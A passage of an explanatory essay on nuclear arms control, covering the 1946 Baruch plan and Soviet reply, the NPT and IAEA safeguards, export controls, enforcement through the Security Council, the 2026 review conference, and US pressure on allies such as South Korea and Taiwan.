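In 1946, the United States was the only country with the bomb, and it offered to hand the most dangerous parts of atomic energy to an international body. Governments had just created the United Nations, but they discussed nothing as drastic for any other weapon. The Soviet Union rejected the offer, and historians still disagree about whether it would have accepted any version.

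### Owning the plants instead of inspecting them

In January 1946 Secretary of State Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study atomic safeguards for the coming UN talks. The committee passed the work to five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos, guided them on the science. The other three were executives from the chemical, electrical and telephone industries.

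In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious idea they had started with seven weeks earlier, that governments would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check. Because civilian plants can also make bomb material, inspectors would have to follow everything the operators did. One uranium enrichment plant of the type then in use might need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, probably including students. Few good engineers would want such a job, and people who only policed others would not recognise a factory built on an unfamiliar principle. Barnard and his colleagues thought national rivalry would make all this worse, because a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason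 to cheat too.

The consultants instead proposed what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that made fissile material in dangerous amounts. It would also do its own research, including on explosives, so that it knew what to look for. Governments and companies could still use small research reactors and, under licence, some power stations. The consultants thought this was manageable because nobody can start a chain reaction without uranium, so controlling the uranium would give the Authority control over every later step.

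International ownership would make the inspectors' job much easier. Any enrichment plant not run by the Authority would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would not have to show that some of the product was being diverted, as they must when countries may run their own plants. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, call this kind of arrangement an international monopoly and think it should be reconsidered for AI. They describe the same tradeoff, in which monitoring is less intrusive but states may lose some sovereignty.

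The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. If the system broke down, each government could seize the plants on its soil, so no country would start far ahead. A seizure would warn other states, and they would have time to respond before the first bomb was ready. The plan relied partly on denaturing, which meant adulterating fissile material so that it could fuel a reactor but not a bomb. Diluting enriched uranium with uranium-238 does this until someone enriches it again, but no such treatment works for plutonium.

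The consultants left open when the United States would stop making bombs, but they insisted that "any nation such as the United States" should still be relatively secure if the plan failed.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, explains that the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing after Baruch pledged in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He staffed his delegation mainly with bankers, and the consultants declined to stay on under him.

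Baruch presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946) to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He kept the Authority but left more mining and refining to private companies. His largest addition was punishment for countries that broke the rules. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto this, and Baruch wanted to remove the veto in cases of atomic violations. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

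Abolishing the veto would probably have achieved little. Anyone punishing the Soviet Union or the United States for building bombs would have had to threaten war, and a UN vote would not have made that easier. TIME's *The Inflexibles* observed at the time that a country willing to commit a major violation would probably also refuse to accept punishment. But the clause abolishing the veto gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to object. According to TIME's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates were privately calling it "unrealistic" on the day of the speech.

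Baruch also set out a firmer order of events than the consultants had. The system of control would come into force in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the system was working and punishments were in place.

### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed this order. Under the terms reported in the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, governments would sign a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy all existing ones within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violators. Meanwhile, two committees would study how to share scientific information and prevent harmful uses. The plan would keep the Security Council veto.

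The United States and the Soviet Union never came close to agreement. In July the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and Gromyko told the commission that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that he also dismissed inspection, saying it could never guarantee security. That autumn a committee of scientists found no technical reason to think control impossible, but it did not consider whether governments would accept it. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and Baruch resigned within days.

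In June 1947 the Soviet government offered a more specific plan, in which countries would keep their own mines and plants and an international commission would inspect them periodically. The Western governments rejected this because the consultants had judged such an arrangement too weak. In late 1948 the Soviet government suggested bringing a weapons ban and a control treaty into force at the same time, which narrowed the dispute over timing but not over ownership. By then the UN Atomic Energy Commission had declared an impasse. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and in November the General Assembly suspended the commission's work.

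### Who has to go first

Each government proposed starting with the step that required the biggest sacrifice from the other side. The table shows who would have been in danger if the process had stopped at each step.

| Step | What each side gives up | Side at risk if the deal collapses here |
|---|---|---|
| **American plan** | | |
| 1. Treaty, then a survey of uranium and thorium | The Soviet Union reveals its deposits; the United States explains enough science for others to judge the plan | Soviet Union, which has given away secrets useful to American bombers |
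| 2. The Authority takes over raw materials | Both lose their own uranium supply, but the United States already has bombs | Soviet Union, whose bomb programme has no fuel |
| 3. The Authority takes over production plants | The United States hands over its plants and production methods; the Soviet Union gives up building its own | Mainly the Soviet Union, since the American bombs remain |
| 4. The United States disposes of its bombs | The United States loses its monopoly | United States, if another country seizes the Authority's plants |
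| **Soviet plan** | | |
| 1. Ban, with all bombs destroyed in three months | The United States disarms; the Soviet Union promises not to build | United States, which has lost its counterweight to the Red Army |
| 2. National laws against violations in six months | Each government promises to police itself | United States, which can't check Soviet plants |
| 3. International control, on terms still to be settled | Unknown, and subject to the veto | United States, until Moscow agrees to terms |

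A little algebra shows why neither would go first. Let *G* be what a government gains if the whole deal goes through, *L* what it loses if it takes its step and the other side then stops, and *q* the chance that the other side carries on. Going first is worthwhile only if

*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*, which means *q* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If keeping a deal that the rival breaks is four times as bad as success is good, a government has to be more than 80% sure that its rival will comply. Negotiators usually lower this threshold by splitting the exchange into small steps. If each step risks only a quarter of what success is worth, the government needs to be just over 20% sure.

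Exchanging concessions in small steps was difficult in 1946 because the two sides had such different things to trade. The United States had finished bombs, while the Soviet Union had a bomb programme and secrecy, which it could not regain once it had handed over a map of its uranium deposits. The Americans could in principle have dismantled a bomb for every Soviet mine that the Authority took over, but they had only nine bombs. That number was so secret that even Truman did not get a formal briefing on it until April 1947, and a bomb-by-bomb exchange would have revealed how weak the American monopoly was.

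The plan carried some early risk for the Americans, since Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss it might save another country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history written with AI governance in mind, point out that the United States would have given up little in the early stages and could have stopped partway with few losses, which they call a "hidden U.S. veto". Baruch inherited much of this veto from the consultants. They had required that the United States remain secure if the plan failed, and in Moscow this would have looked like permission for the Americans to stop once the Soviet Union had opened up.

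### Four explanations

One explanation is that Stalin would have refused any terms. The evidence on this has improved since Russian archives released his correspondence with Molotov, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb was already ten months old when Baruch presented his plan. In October 1946 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientist in the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Molotov proposed adding a point about international control, since the Americans were attacking its absence, and Stalin agreed within two days. They were trying to win an argument, and Holloway sees no sign in this exchange that they thought an agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that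 Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

Gromyko was speaking with hindsight, and the Soviet crash programme could also have been insurance in case the talks failed. The United States also kept making bombs during the talks. But historians have not found any document showing that Stalin considered terms for stopping. Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, so Stalin's refusal may have depended partly on what he expected the United States to do.

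Others argue that the Americans wrote their terms to be refused. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock, who regards Baruch's plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. They themselves suggest that Baruch had more ordinary motives. He wanted to be the author of the proposal, to limit American losses if it failed, and to protect private business. But they conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating only for propaganda. This fits TIME's report that in December Baruch gave Gromyko three days to agree.

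Yet the consultants seem to have been sincere, and their version probably would not have done better. Gromyko objected to much more than the veto. In March 1947 he told the Security Council that an authority with such powers of ownership would interfere in the Soviet economy, and that its majority could not be expected to treat his country fairly. The Soviet Union had just lost a vote by ten to none, so it had some reason to worry about this. Baruch's changes made the plan easier to reject, but foreign ownership of Soviet mines was already central to the consultants' version.

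Secrecy and espionage also hurt the plan. In February 1946, while the consultants were still working, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had sought atomic secrets. That summer Congress passed a law that stopped the government from sharing industrial atomic information even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Wu thinks the law may have made other countries doubt that the United States would ever give up its monopoly. At the UN, the Soviet scientist on the technical committee called the information it had "limited and incomplete". Spying also made the American offer less valuable to Moscow, because it had already given the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb. More openness in 1946 would have created some goodwill without changing which countries had bombs.

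The remaining explanation is that the American monopoly gave neither side a reason to settle. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, and anyone who believed him had little reason to hurry to give up the American ones. Stalin knew how far his own scientists had got and could wait for them to build one. The United States was also sending its soldiers home. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, Washington would not give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls while Soviet troops seemed to threaten Europe.

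The American monopoly on the bomb explains the lack of urgency well, but there is evidence that it wasn't the main obstacle. Byrnes moved towards cooperation in late 1945 after the bomb had failed to help him in London, so the monopoly's disappointing results encouraged the offer. And if the monopoly had been the main obstacle, a deal should have become easier once it ended. Instead, the talks stopped and Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

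Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Removing the causes one at a time supports this conclusion. Without the veto clause, the Soviet Union would still have had to hand its uranium to a body in which its rivals held a majority. If the plan had required the United States to give up its bombs first, the Senate would almost certainly have rejected the treaty. If the two governments had trusted each other enough not to care about the order of steps, they would have had little need for the Authority.

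Zaidi and Dafoe are more interested in how such a radical plan became American policy at all. They argue that people had just lived through a terrible war and seen what the bomb did to two cities, that the United States was already helping to build new international institutions, and that the scientists who made the bomb lobbied hard for international control. But the support was shallow, and some of it was cynical. They warn that this is a single case and that they rely mostly on American records. Their verdict is most convincing for the terms proposed in 1946. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb and begin talks before it was ready. They refused, so nobody knows whether an earlier approach would have worked. Stalin's spies had already told him about the project, though, and he had started a small one of his own.

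### What survived in 1957

President Eisenhower returned to the subject in December 1953 with a much smaller proposal, which he called Atoms for Peace. Governments would donate some of their fissile material to an international agency, which would lend it for peaceful projects. In May 1954 Molotov objected, telling Dulles that power reactors would spread bomb material around the world. The consultants had made the same point in 1946, but Dulles did not know it, and an adviser, Gerard Smith, later had to explain that Molotov was right.

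The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 with an international staff and the two purposes that Lilienthal's group had proposed, to promote peaceful atomic energy and to keep it peaceful. Governments and companies kept the mines and plants, and the agency checks the material in them, which is close to the system that Lilienthal's group had rejected. The agency's founding statute contains one remnant of the older idea, the power to require countries under its safeguards to deposit surplus plutonium with it, but governments have never let the agency use that power.

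## How do the nonproliferation treaty and its inspections work?

For its first decade, the IAEA could inspect only what a government had agreed to show it, often a single reactor that a foreign supplier had sold on that condition. The government could legally run other reactors without inspection. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in March 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to put all their peaceful nuclear material under inspection. Almost every country has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

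### What each side promised

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles. It divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and all others. The nuclear-weapon states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its bombs.

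Article I forbids the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or to help other countries make them. Under Article II, every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help making them. Article I still lets the United States keep bombs in allied countries in Europe as long as Americans control them. And because the treaty does not define "manufacture", a government can enrich uranium well beyond what its reactors need without clearly breaking Article II, provided inspectors can account for the uranium.

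Article III requires the members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. No member may export nuclear material to these countries, or equipment specially designed to make it, unless safeguards will apply. The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International explains that they let inspectors into selected facilities under voluntary agreements, which also allow these states to withdraw material from safeguards. Article III covers only peaceful activities, so a country without nuclear weapons can withdraw uranium from safeguards to fuel a submarine, once it has agreed arrangements with the IAEA. Australia and Brazil plan to build nuclear-powered submarines.

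In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The American consultants of 1946 would have disliked this article most, because it lets a government build its own enrichment plant and so legally acquire the hardest part of a weapons programme.

Article VI requires every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. For the five nuclear-weapon states, this is a promise about their own arsenals. The article sets no deadline, and no inspectors check whether members comply.

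Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain its decision to the other members and the UN Security Council, but nobody has to accept the explanation. A government could therefore build up enriched uranium under inspection and then withdraw. The treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Amending the treaty to close its gaps is nearly impossible because an amendment needs the votes of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's board. Even then, it binds only the countries that ratify it.

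### Following the material

Safeguards resemble a financial audit. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary describes each step. A country that signs a safeguards agreement must first send the agency a list of all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also sends the design of each plant that handles the material, and inspectors compare the building with the drawings so that they know every route by which material could leave.

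The agency then divides each plant into areas whose contents can be balanced like an account. The operator records every delivery and shipment, the government reports these changes monthly, and from time to time, usually once a year, the operator counts what is there. The amount unaccounted for is

(opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

For fuel rods and sealed drums, which people can count, the gap between the books and the stock should be zero. Powders, liquids and gases are harder to account for, because every measurement has some error and some of the material sticks to the pipes. Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, takes in 1,000 kg and ships 990 kg. Its books show 60 kg, but the operator finds only 55 kg. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% at such plants, or 10 kg here, so the 5 kg gap could easily be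 measurement error.

At the same plant, inspectors who relied on the annual balance alone would probably miss the removal of 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb. If they treated a gap as suspicious only when it exceeded two standard errors (20 kg), they would notice such a loss about 12% of the time. Calculating the balance every month would bring the error below 1 kg and expose a sudden removal of 8 kg. But an operator who removed two-thirds of a kilogram each month could still hide the loss within the error for a while.

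Inspectors therefore check the material as well as the accounting records. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. They may make some routine visits unannounced. They measure the gamma rays and neutrons that the material gives off, and send small samples to a laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria. In storage pools they look for the blue glow that spent fuel produces under water and dummy fuel does not. A government can object to individual inspectors before the agency appoints them.

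Between visits, cameras record activity around the material, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container or door. Some seals are wire loops with unique markings, and others run light through a fibre-optic cable and log each opening. A broken seal does not prove that anything is missing, since seals can break by accident, but inspectors then have to measure the contents again. Seals and cameras also make it harder to have the same fuel counted twice by moving it between plants. Where this is a particular concern, the agency inspects both plants at once.

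Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, a method called environmental sampling. Laboratories can pick out single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across and measure the uranium isotopes in them. If an operator has declared enrichment of up to 5%, a particle enriched to 60% needs an explanation, even if the equipment that made it is no longer there.

The agency reports the results of each inspection to the inspected country's government, usually within 60 days, and its director general reports each year on all countries to the 35-country Board of Governors. By the IAEA's count, its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at more than 1,300 facilities.

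### How much, and how soon?

Inspectors cannot look for every missing gram, so the IAEA has defined a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. It has also estimated how long it would take to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts. The table's goals for detecting a diversion come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
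|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The quantities include an allowance for waste during manufacture. Smaller amounts can still be enough for a bomb, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium and later designs needed less.

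A government that had everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 10 days, so inspectors who aim to detect missing plutonium within a month might not notice until the parts were finished. Early warning is much more realistic for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment first. A country with a stock of separated plutonium could also finish its bomb parts during the three months' notice required to leave the treaty, though it would be breaking the treaty and inspectors would probably see the plutonium being removed.

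### Opening 20 containers out of 100

A store may hold far more containers than inspectors have time to measure, so they choose some at random. Suppose there are 100 containers of plutonium, that someone has emptied 10 and refilled them with something else, and that inspectors open 20. The first emptied container escapes if it is among the 80 that stay closed, a chance of 80 in 100. If it does, 79 of the remaining 99 places are still safe for the second, and so on. The chance that all 10 escape is

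(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × … × (71/91) ≈ 0.095.

If 10 containers are false and inspectors open a fifth of all the containers, they find at least one false container about 90% of the time. One is enough to start an investigation.

The IAEA uses a short formula for the number of containers to check, *n*:

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)).

*N* is the number of containers, *β* the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and *D* how many containers someone would have to empty to get a significant quantity. The formula gives 21 for the example above. The answer depends heavily on how much each container holds, as the table shows for a store of 100 containers.

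| Plutonium in each container | Containers to empty for 8 kg | To check for a 20% chance of detection | For 50% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 kg | 10 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 2 kg | 4 | 6 | 16 | 44 |
| 8 kg | 1 | 20 | 50 | 90 |

If one container holds enough material for a bomb, random sampling saves little work, and sealing every container and checking the seals makes more sense. The three chances of detection are the agency's standard low, medium and high levels, so inspectors do not always aim for 90%.

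The calculation also assumes that inspectors can recognise a false container when they open it. An operator could instead remove a tenth of the plutonium from each of the 100 small containers and again end up with 8 kg. Every container the inspectors opened would then be missing plutonium, but only a fairly precise measurement would show it. Inspectors therefore check many items with quick instruments and a few in the laboratory.

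### Plants that nobody declared

Inspectors could open all 100 containers and still not learn about a plant that the government left off its list. A country could mine its own uranium, enrich it in a hidden plant and keep accurate records everywhere else. Stricter checks at declared plants may make a hidden plant more attractive. If a government has a 90% chance of being caught at a declared plant and a 30% chance at a hidden one, it will choose the hidden one, and it will still do so if the 90% rises to 99%.

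Before the 1990s, inspectors focused on material that governments had declared, and on routine visits they could go only to agreed points in a plant. The IAEA could request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it had to consult the government first and needed its agreement to enter. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while passing its regular inspections. In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

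Under the protocol, a government describes its whole nuclear industry, including mines, research that involves no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can then look for inconsistencies. If a factory has made 2,000 centrifuge rotors but the declared enrichment plant has only 1,000, the government has to explain where the others are. Inspectors also compare the declaration with trade records, scientific papers, satellite images and information from other governments. The IAEA has no spies of its own, so its chance of finding a well-hidden plant depends partly on intelligence from its most powerful members and on whether it can trust that intelligence.

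If something looks wrong, inspectors can visit and take environmental samples with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already inspecting the site. A government may cover equipment or restrict routes to protect commercial and security secrets, but it must leave the inspectors some way to answer their question. The protocol still falls well short of a right to search anywhere. Inspectors are not allowed to check every declaration routinely, and they need the board's approval to sample the air and soil of a whole region for traces of a secret plant.

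The protocol is also voluntary. According to the IAEA, 182 countries had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force in 2024, but 45 of them had not brought the protocol into force, including Argentina and Brazil, which both have enrichment technology. Among the 137 countries that had both, the agency concluded that *all* nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. This is not an accusation, and usually means that the agency has not finished its assessment.

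### Controlling what suppliers sell

A hidden plant is easier to prevent, or at least to notice, if its builders have to buy parts abroad. India's 1974 nuclear test showed how little the existing rules did to control such trade. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. In 1975, seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. They included France, which had not joined the NPT, and the Soviet Union. Their Nuclear Suppliers Group published its first rules in 1978 and now has 48 members.

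The group keeps one list of goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactor vessels, and another of goods that also have ordinary uses, such as precision machine tools and high-strength metals. It added the second list in 1992, after inspectors learned how much of this equipment Iraq had bought from Western firms. Since then, members have also required most buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material before selling them anything on the nuclear list. This gives a country outside the NPT a commercial reason to accept inspections.

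The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own export licences. Members decide by consensus, but a powerful member can still get an exception. In 2008 the group agreed, under strong American pressure, to let its members sell reactors and fuel to India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. Smugglers can also buy from countries outside the group. Abdul Qadeer Khan's network had centrifuge parts made for Libya in Malaysia, which was not a member. The UN Security Council responded in 2004 by requiring every country to control such exports.

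Export controls have mostly delayed weapons programmes. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all built centrifuges despite them. The controls also cause political friction, because many developing countries regard the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a cartel that takes back part of what Article IV promised them. Its members answer that the right to nuclear energy depends on complying with Articles I and II, and that no article obliges any particular country to sell a centrifuge.

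### Where enforcement stops

When inspectors cannot get a satisfactory explanation, the case goes to the Board of Governors. The board can vote that a country has failed to comply, cut off the agency's technical help, and report the case to the Security Council. Only the Security Council can authorise force or order sanctions that bind every UN member. Its five permanent members, which are also the five countries the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. Each can use it to block punishment of itself or of a country it chooses to protect.

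The board has reported Iran to the UN Security Council twice. After the first report in 2006, the council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and passed a series of sanctions when it did not (Davenport and Rostampour, 2026, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*). On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. This time Russia and China voted against, and they joined Iran in a statement that the decision had no legal basis. *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (Liechtenstein, 2026) describes new sanctions as unlikely because both countries have a veto. The board had been considering the second referral since it found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, more than a year earlier.

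The legal procedure was the same in both cases, but relations between the great powers were much worse by 2026. Russia and China could also point out, as they could not 20 years earlier, that the United States and Israel had bombed the plants inspectors wanted to enter. Iran's ambassador told the board that safe access was "materially impossible".

If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a government that cheats, but the Security Council has only a 10% chance of agreeing on a punishment, the government faces a 9% chance of being punished by the council. Doubling the chance of agreement would raise that to 18%, while perfect inspections would raise it only to 10%. Detection still has some value without the council, because other countries can impose their own sanctions, stop trading or use force. Enforcement then depends on the power and interests of the countries that choose to act.

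Negotiators have found one way to limit the veto. When the Security Council suspended its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, it agreed that the sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned over Russian and Chinese objections. But the permanent members had to accept the arrangement in advance, while they still agreed about Iran, and Russia and China have refused to recognise the result.

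### The 2026 conference and the stalled promise

NPT members meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. They try to agree on a final document by consensus, so in practice a single country can block it. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), diplomats from 130 countries negotiated for four weeks in New York until 22 May, when the conference president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, announced that they could not agree, without ever putting the eight-page draft to them for a decision.

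One important reason was paragraph 15 of the draft, which said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the United States insisted that the text criticize Iran. Iran refused to be singled out, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its facilities, which had been under safeguards. This was the third failure in a row. In 2015 the United States had blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia had objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

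In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) blames each failed conference on a single regional dispute and argues that these conferences should not focus on such disputes. Following that advice might have saved a document, but Viet said that delegates had trouble with more than one part of the 2026 draft. In *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 conference*, Khotcholava (2026) also finds continuing divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses.

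Viet called the third failure "disastrous" for the treaty system, but its immediate effects are smaller than that suggests. The treaty and its inspections continue without a final document, and the conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also failed to agree on one. The political loss is greater, because members have not agreed on any new steps since 2010 and these conferences are the main occasion for countries without nuclear weapons to question the five nuclear-weapon states about Article VI.

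Countries without nuclear weapons complain that they kept their side of the bargain by forgoing them, while the five recognized nuclear powers have held on to their arsenals. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that Article VI of the treaty requires governments to hold disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. The nuclear powers reply that the article sets no date, and that the United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War weapons. But most of the reductions came in the 1990s, no treaty now limits the two largest arsenals, and China is adding to its own. Countries without nuclear weapons also lost some of their leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely in exchange for promises that included a ban on nuclear tests. The test ban treaty followed in 1996 but has never entered into force.

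Frustration with this led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it at a UN conference, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. It took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 members. Members may not develop, test, possess or use nuclear weapons, threaten to use them, or let another country station them on their territory. Supporters see it as a way to carry out Article VI and to make nuclear weapons as unacceptable as chemical ones.

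No nuclear-armed state has joined the ban, so it has not removed any warheads. Many of its members already belonged to regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America, Africa, Southeast Asia or the South Pacific. No NATO member has joined either, because joining would mean rejecting the American nuclear protection on which its defence depends. The ban is also weak on inspections. It requires members to keep the safeguards they already have, but does not require them to adopt the Additional Protocol, and it leaves the body that would verify a nuclear power's disarmament to be chosen later.

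So far the five nuclear powers' stalled promise to disarm has not led many countries to leave the NPT, perhaps because members worry at least as much about their neighbours getting the bomb as about the five keeping theirs. But it has made stricter inspections harder to negotiate. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil, which enriches uranium, still has not accepted the Additional Protocol.

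## Was it the treaty or American power that limited the spread of the bomb?

At a news conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them at the time, and nine have them now. Dozens more have the money and skills to build them, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. More than 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons, and most dropped the idea.

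In Craig, Amadae and colleagues' *Roundtable Review 15-35* (2024), the political scientist Tom Sauer objects that a failed forecast does not show that any policy worked. He adds that the number of nuclear powers has risen from five to nine since governments signed the NPT, which is hard to call a success if every additional one is dangerous. Counting finished arsenals also hides how close some other countries are to having the bomb. Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, describes a spectrum of nuclear status instead of a simple division between countries with and without the bomb. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough to make thousands.

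Still, most countries that could have built a bomb did not. The treaty and its inspections may have held them back, or American pressure may have. Many may not have wanted one.

### Protection, and the threat to end it

Besides reducing an ally's need for its own bomb, an American promise of defence gives Washington something to take away.

West Germany depended on American forces to hold off a much larger Soviet army. In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make nuclear weapons on German soil, but a few years later his defence minister negotiated with France and Italy about making them together. Charles de Gaulle ended the project soon after he returned to power in France in June 1958. In the 1960s American officials let the West German government know that it could lose American protection if it sought a bomb, and in November 1969 it signed the NPT. The political scientist Gene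 Gerzhoy calls this alliance coercion, and *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) lists the case among the successes of American policy. But Willy Brandt, who had become chancellor the month before the signing, also wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, and the prospect of a German bomb alarmed Moscow more than almost anything else.

American policy helped start South Korea's nuclear weapons programme and later helped stop it. In 1970 President Nixon decided to withdraw about 20,000 of the roughly 60,000 American troops there, and President Park Chung-hee soon began secret work on a bomb. His government arranged to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. India's 1974 test led American officials to examine such sales more closely. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, after Washington threatened to cancel economic and nuclear contracts. Park still wanted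 the French plant, and the American ambassador warned that the whole security relationship was at stake. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

Taiwan's programme ended in a similar way, but inspectors played a larger part. In 1976 the IAEA found discrepancies in Taiwan's plutonium records. The American ambassador threatened to cut off nuclear, military and economic help, and Taiwan promised to end the programme but did not do so completely. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and an informant for the CIA, fled to the United States, and American officials made Taiwan shut down the reactor that could supply its plutonium. The inspectors gave Washington evidence to act on in 1976, but they could not have forced the shutdown themselves.

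These cases are good evidence that American protection restrained allies, but they leave it unclear which part of the protection mattered. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Hal Brands asks how much of the credit belongs to the promise of protection and how much to the soldiers who made it believable. South Korea's behaviour suggests that the soldiers mattered a great deal. Its defence treaty with the United States stayed the same after 1970, but Park started his programme when some of the troops left.

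American protection can also spread the bomb. Anderson and colleagues point out that an alliance may frighten its adversary into seeking nuclear weapons even as it reassures its members. North Korea, which faces American forces across a border, may be an example. Counting only the allies that gave up nuclear programmes therefore overstates how much American power limited the bomb's spread.

### Sanctions that nobody had to impose

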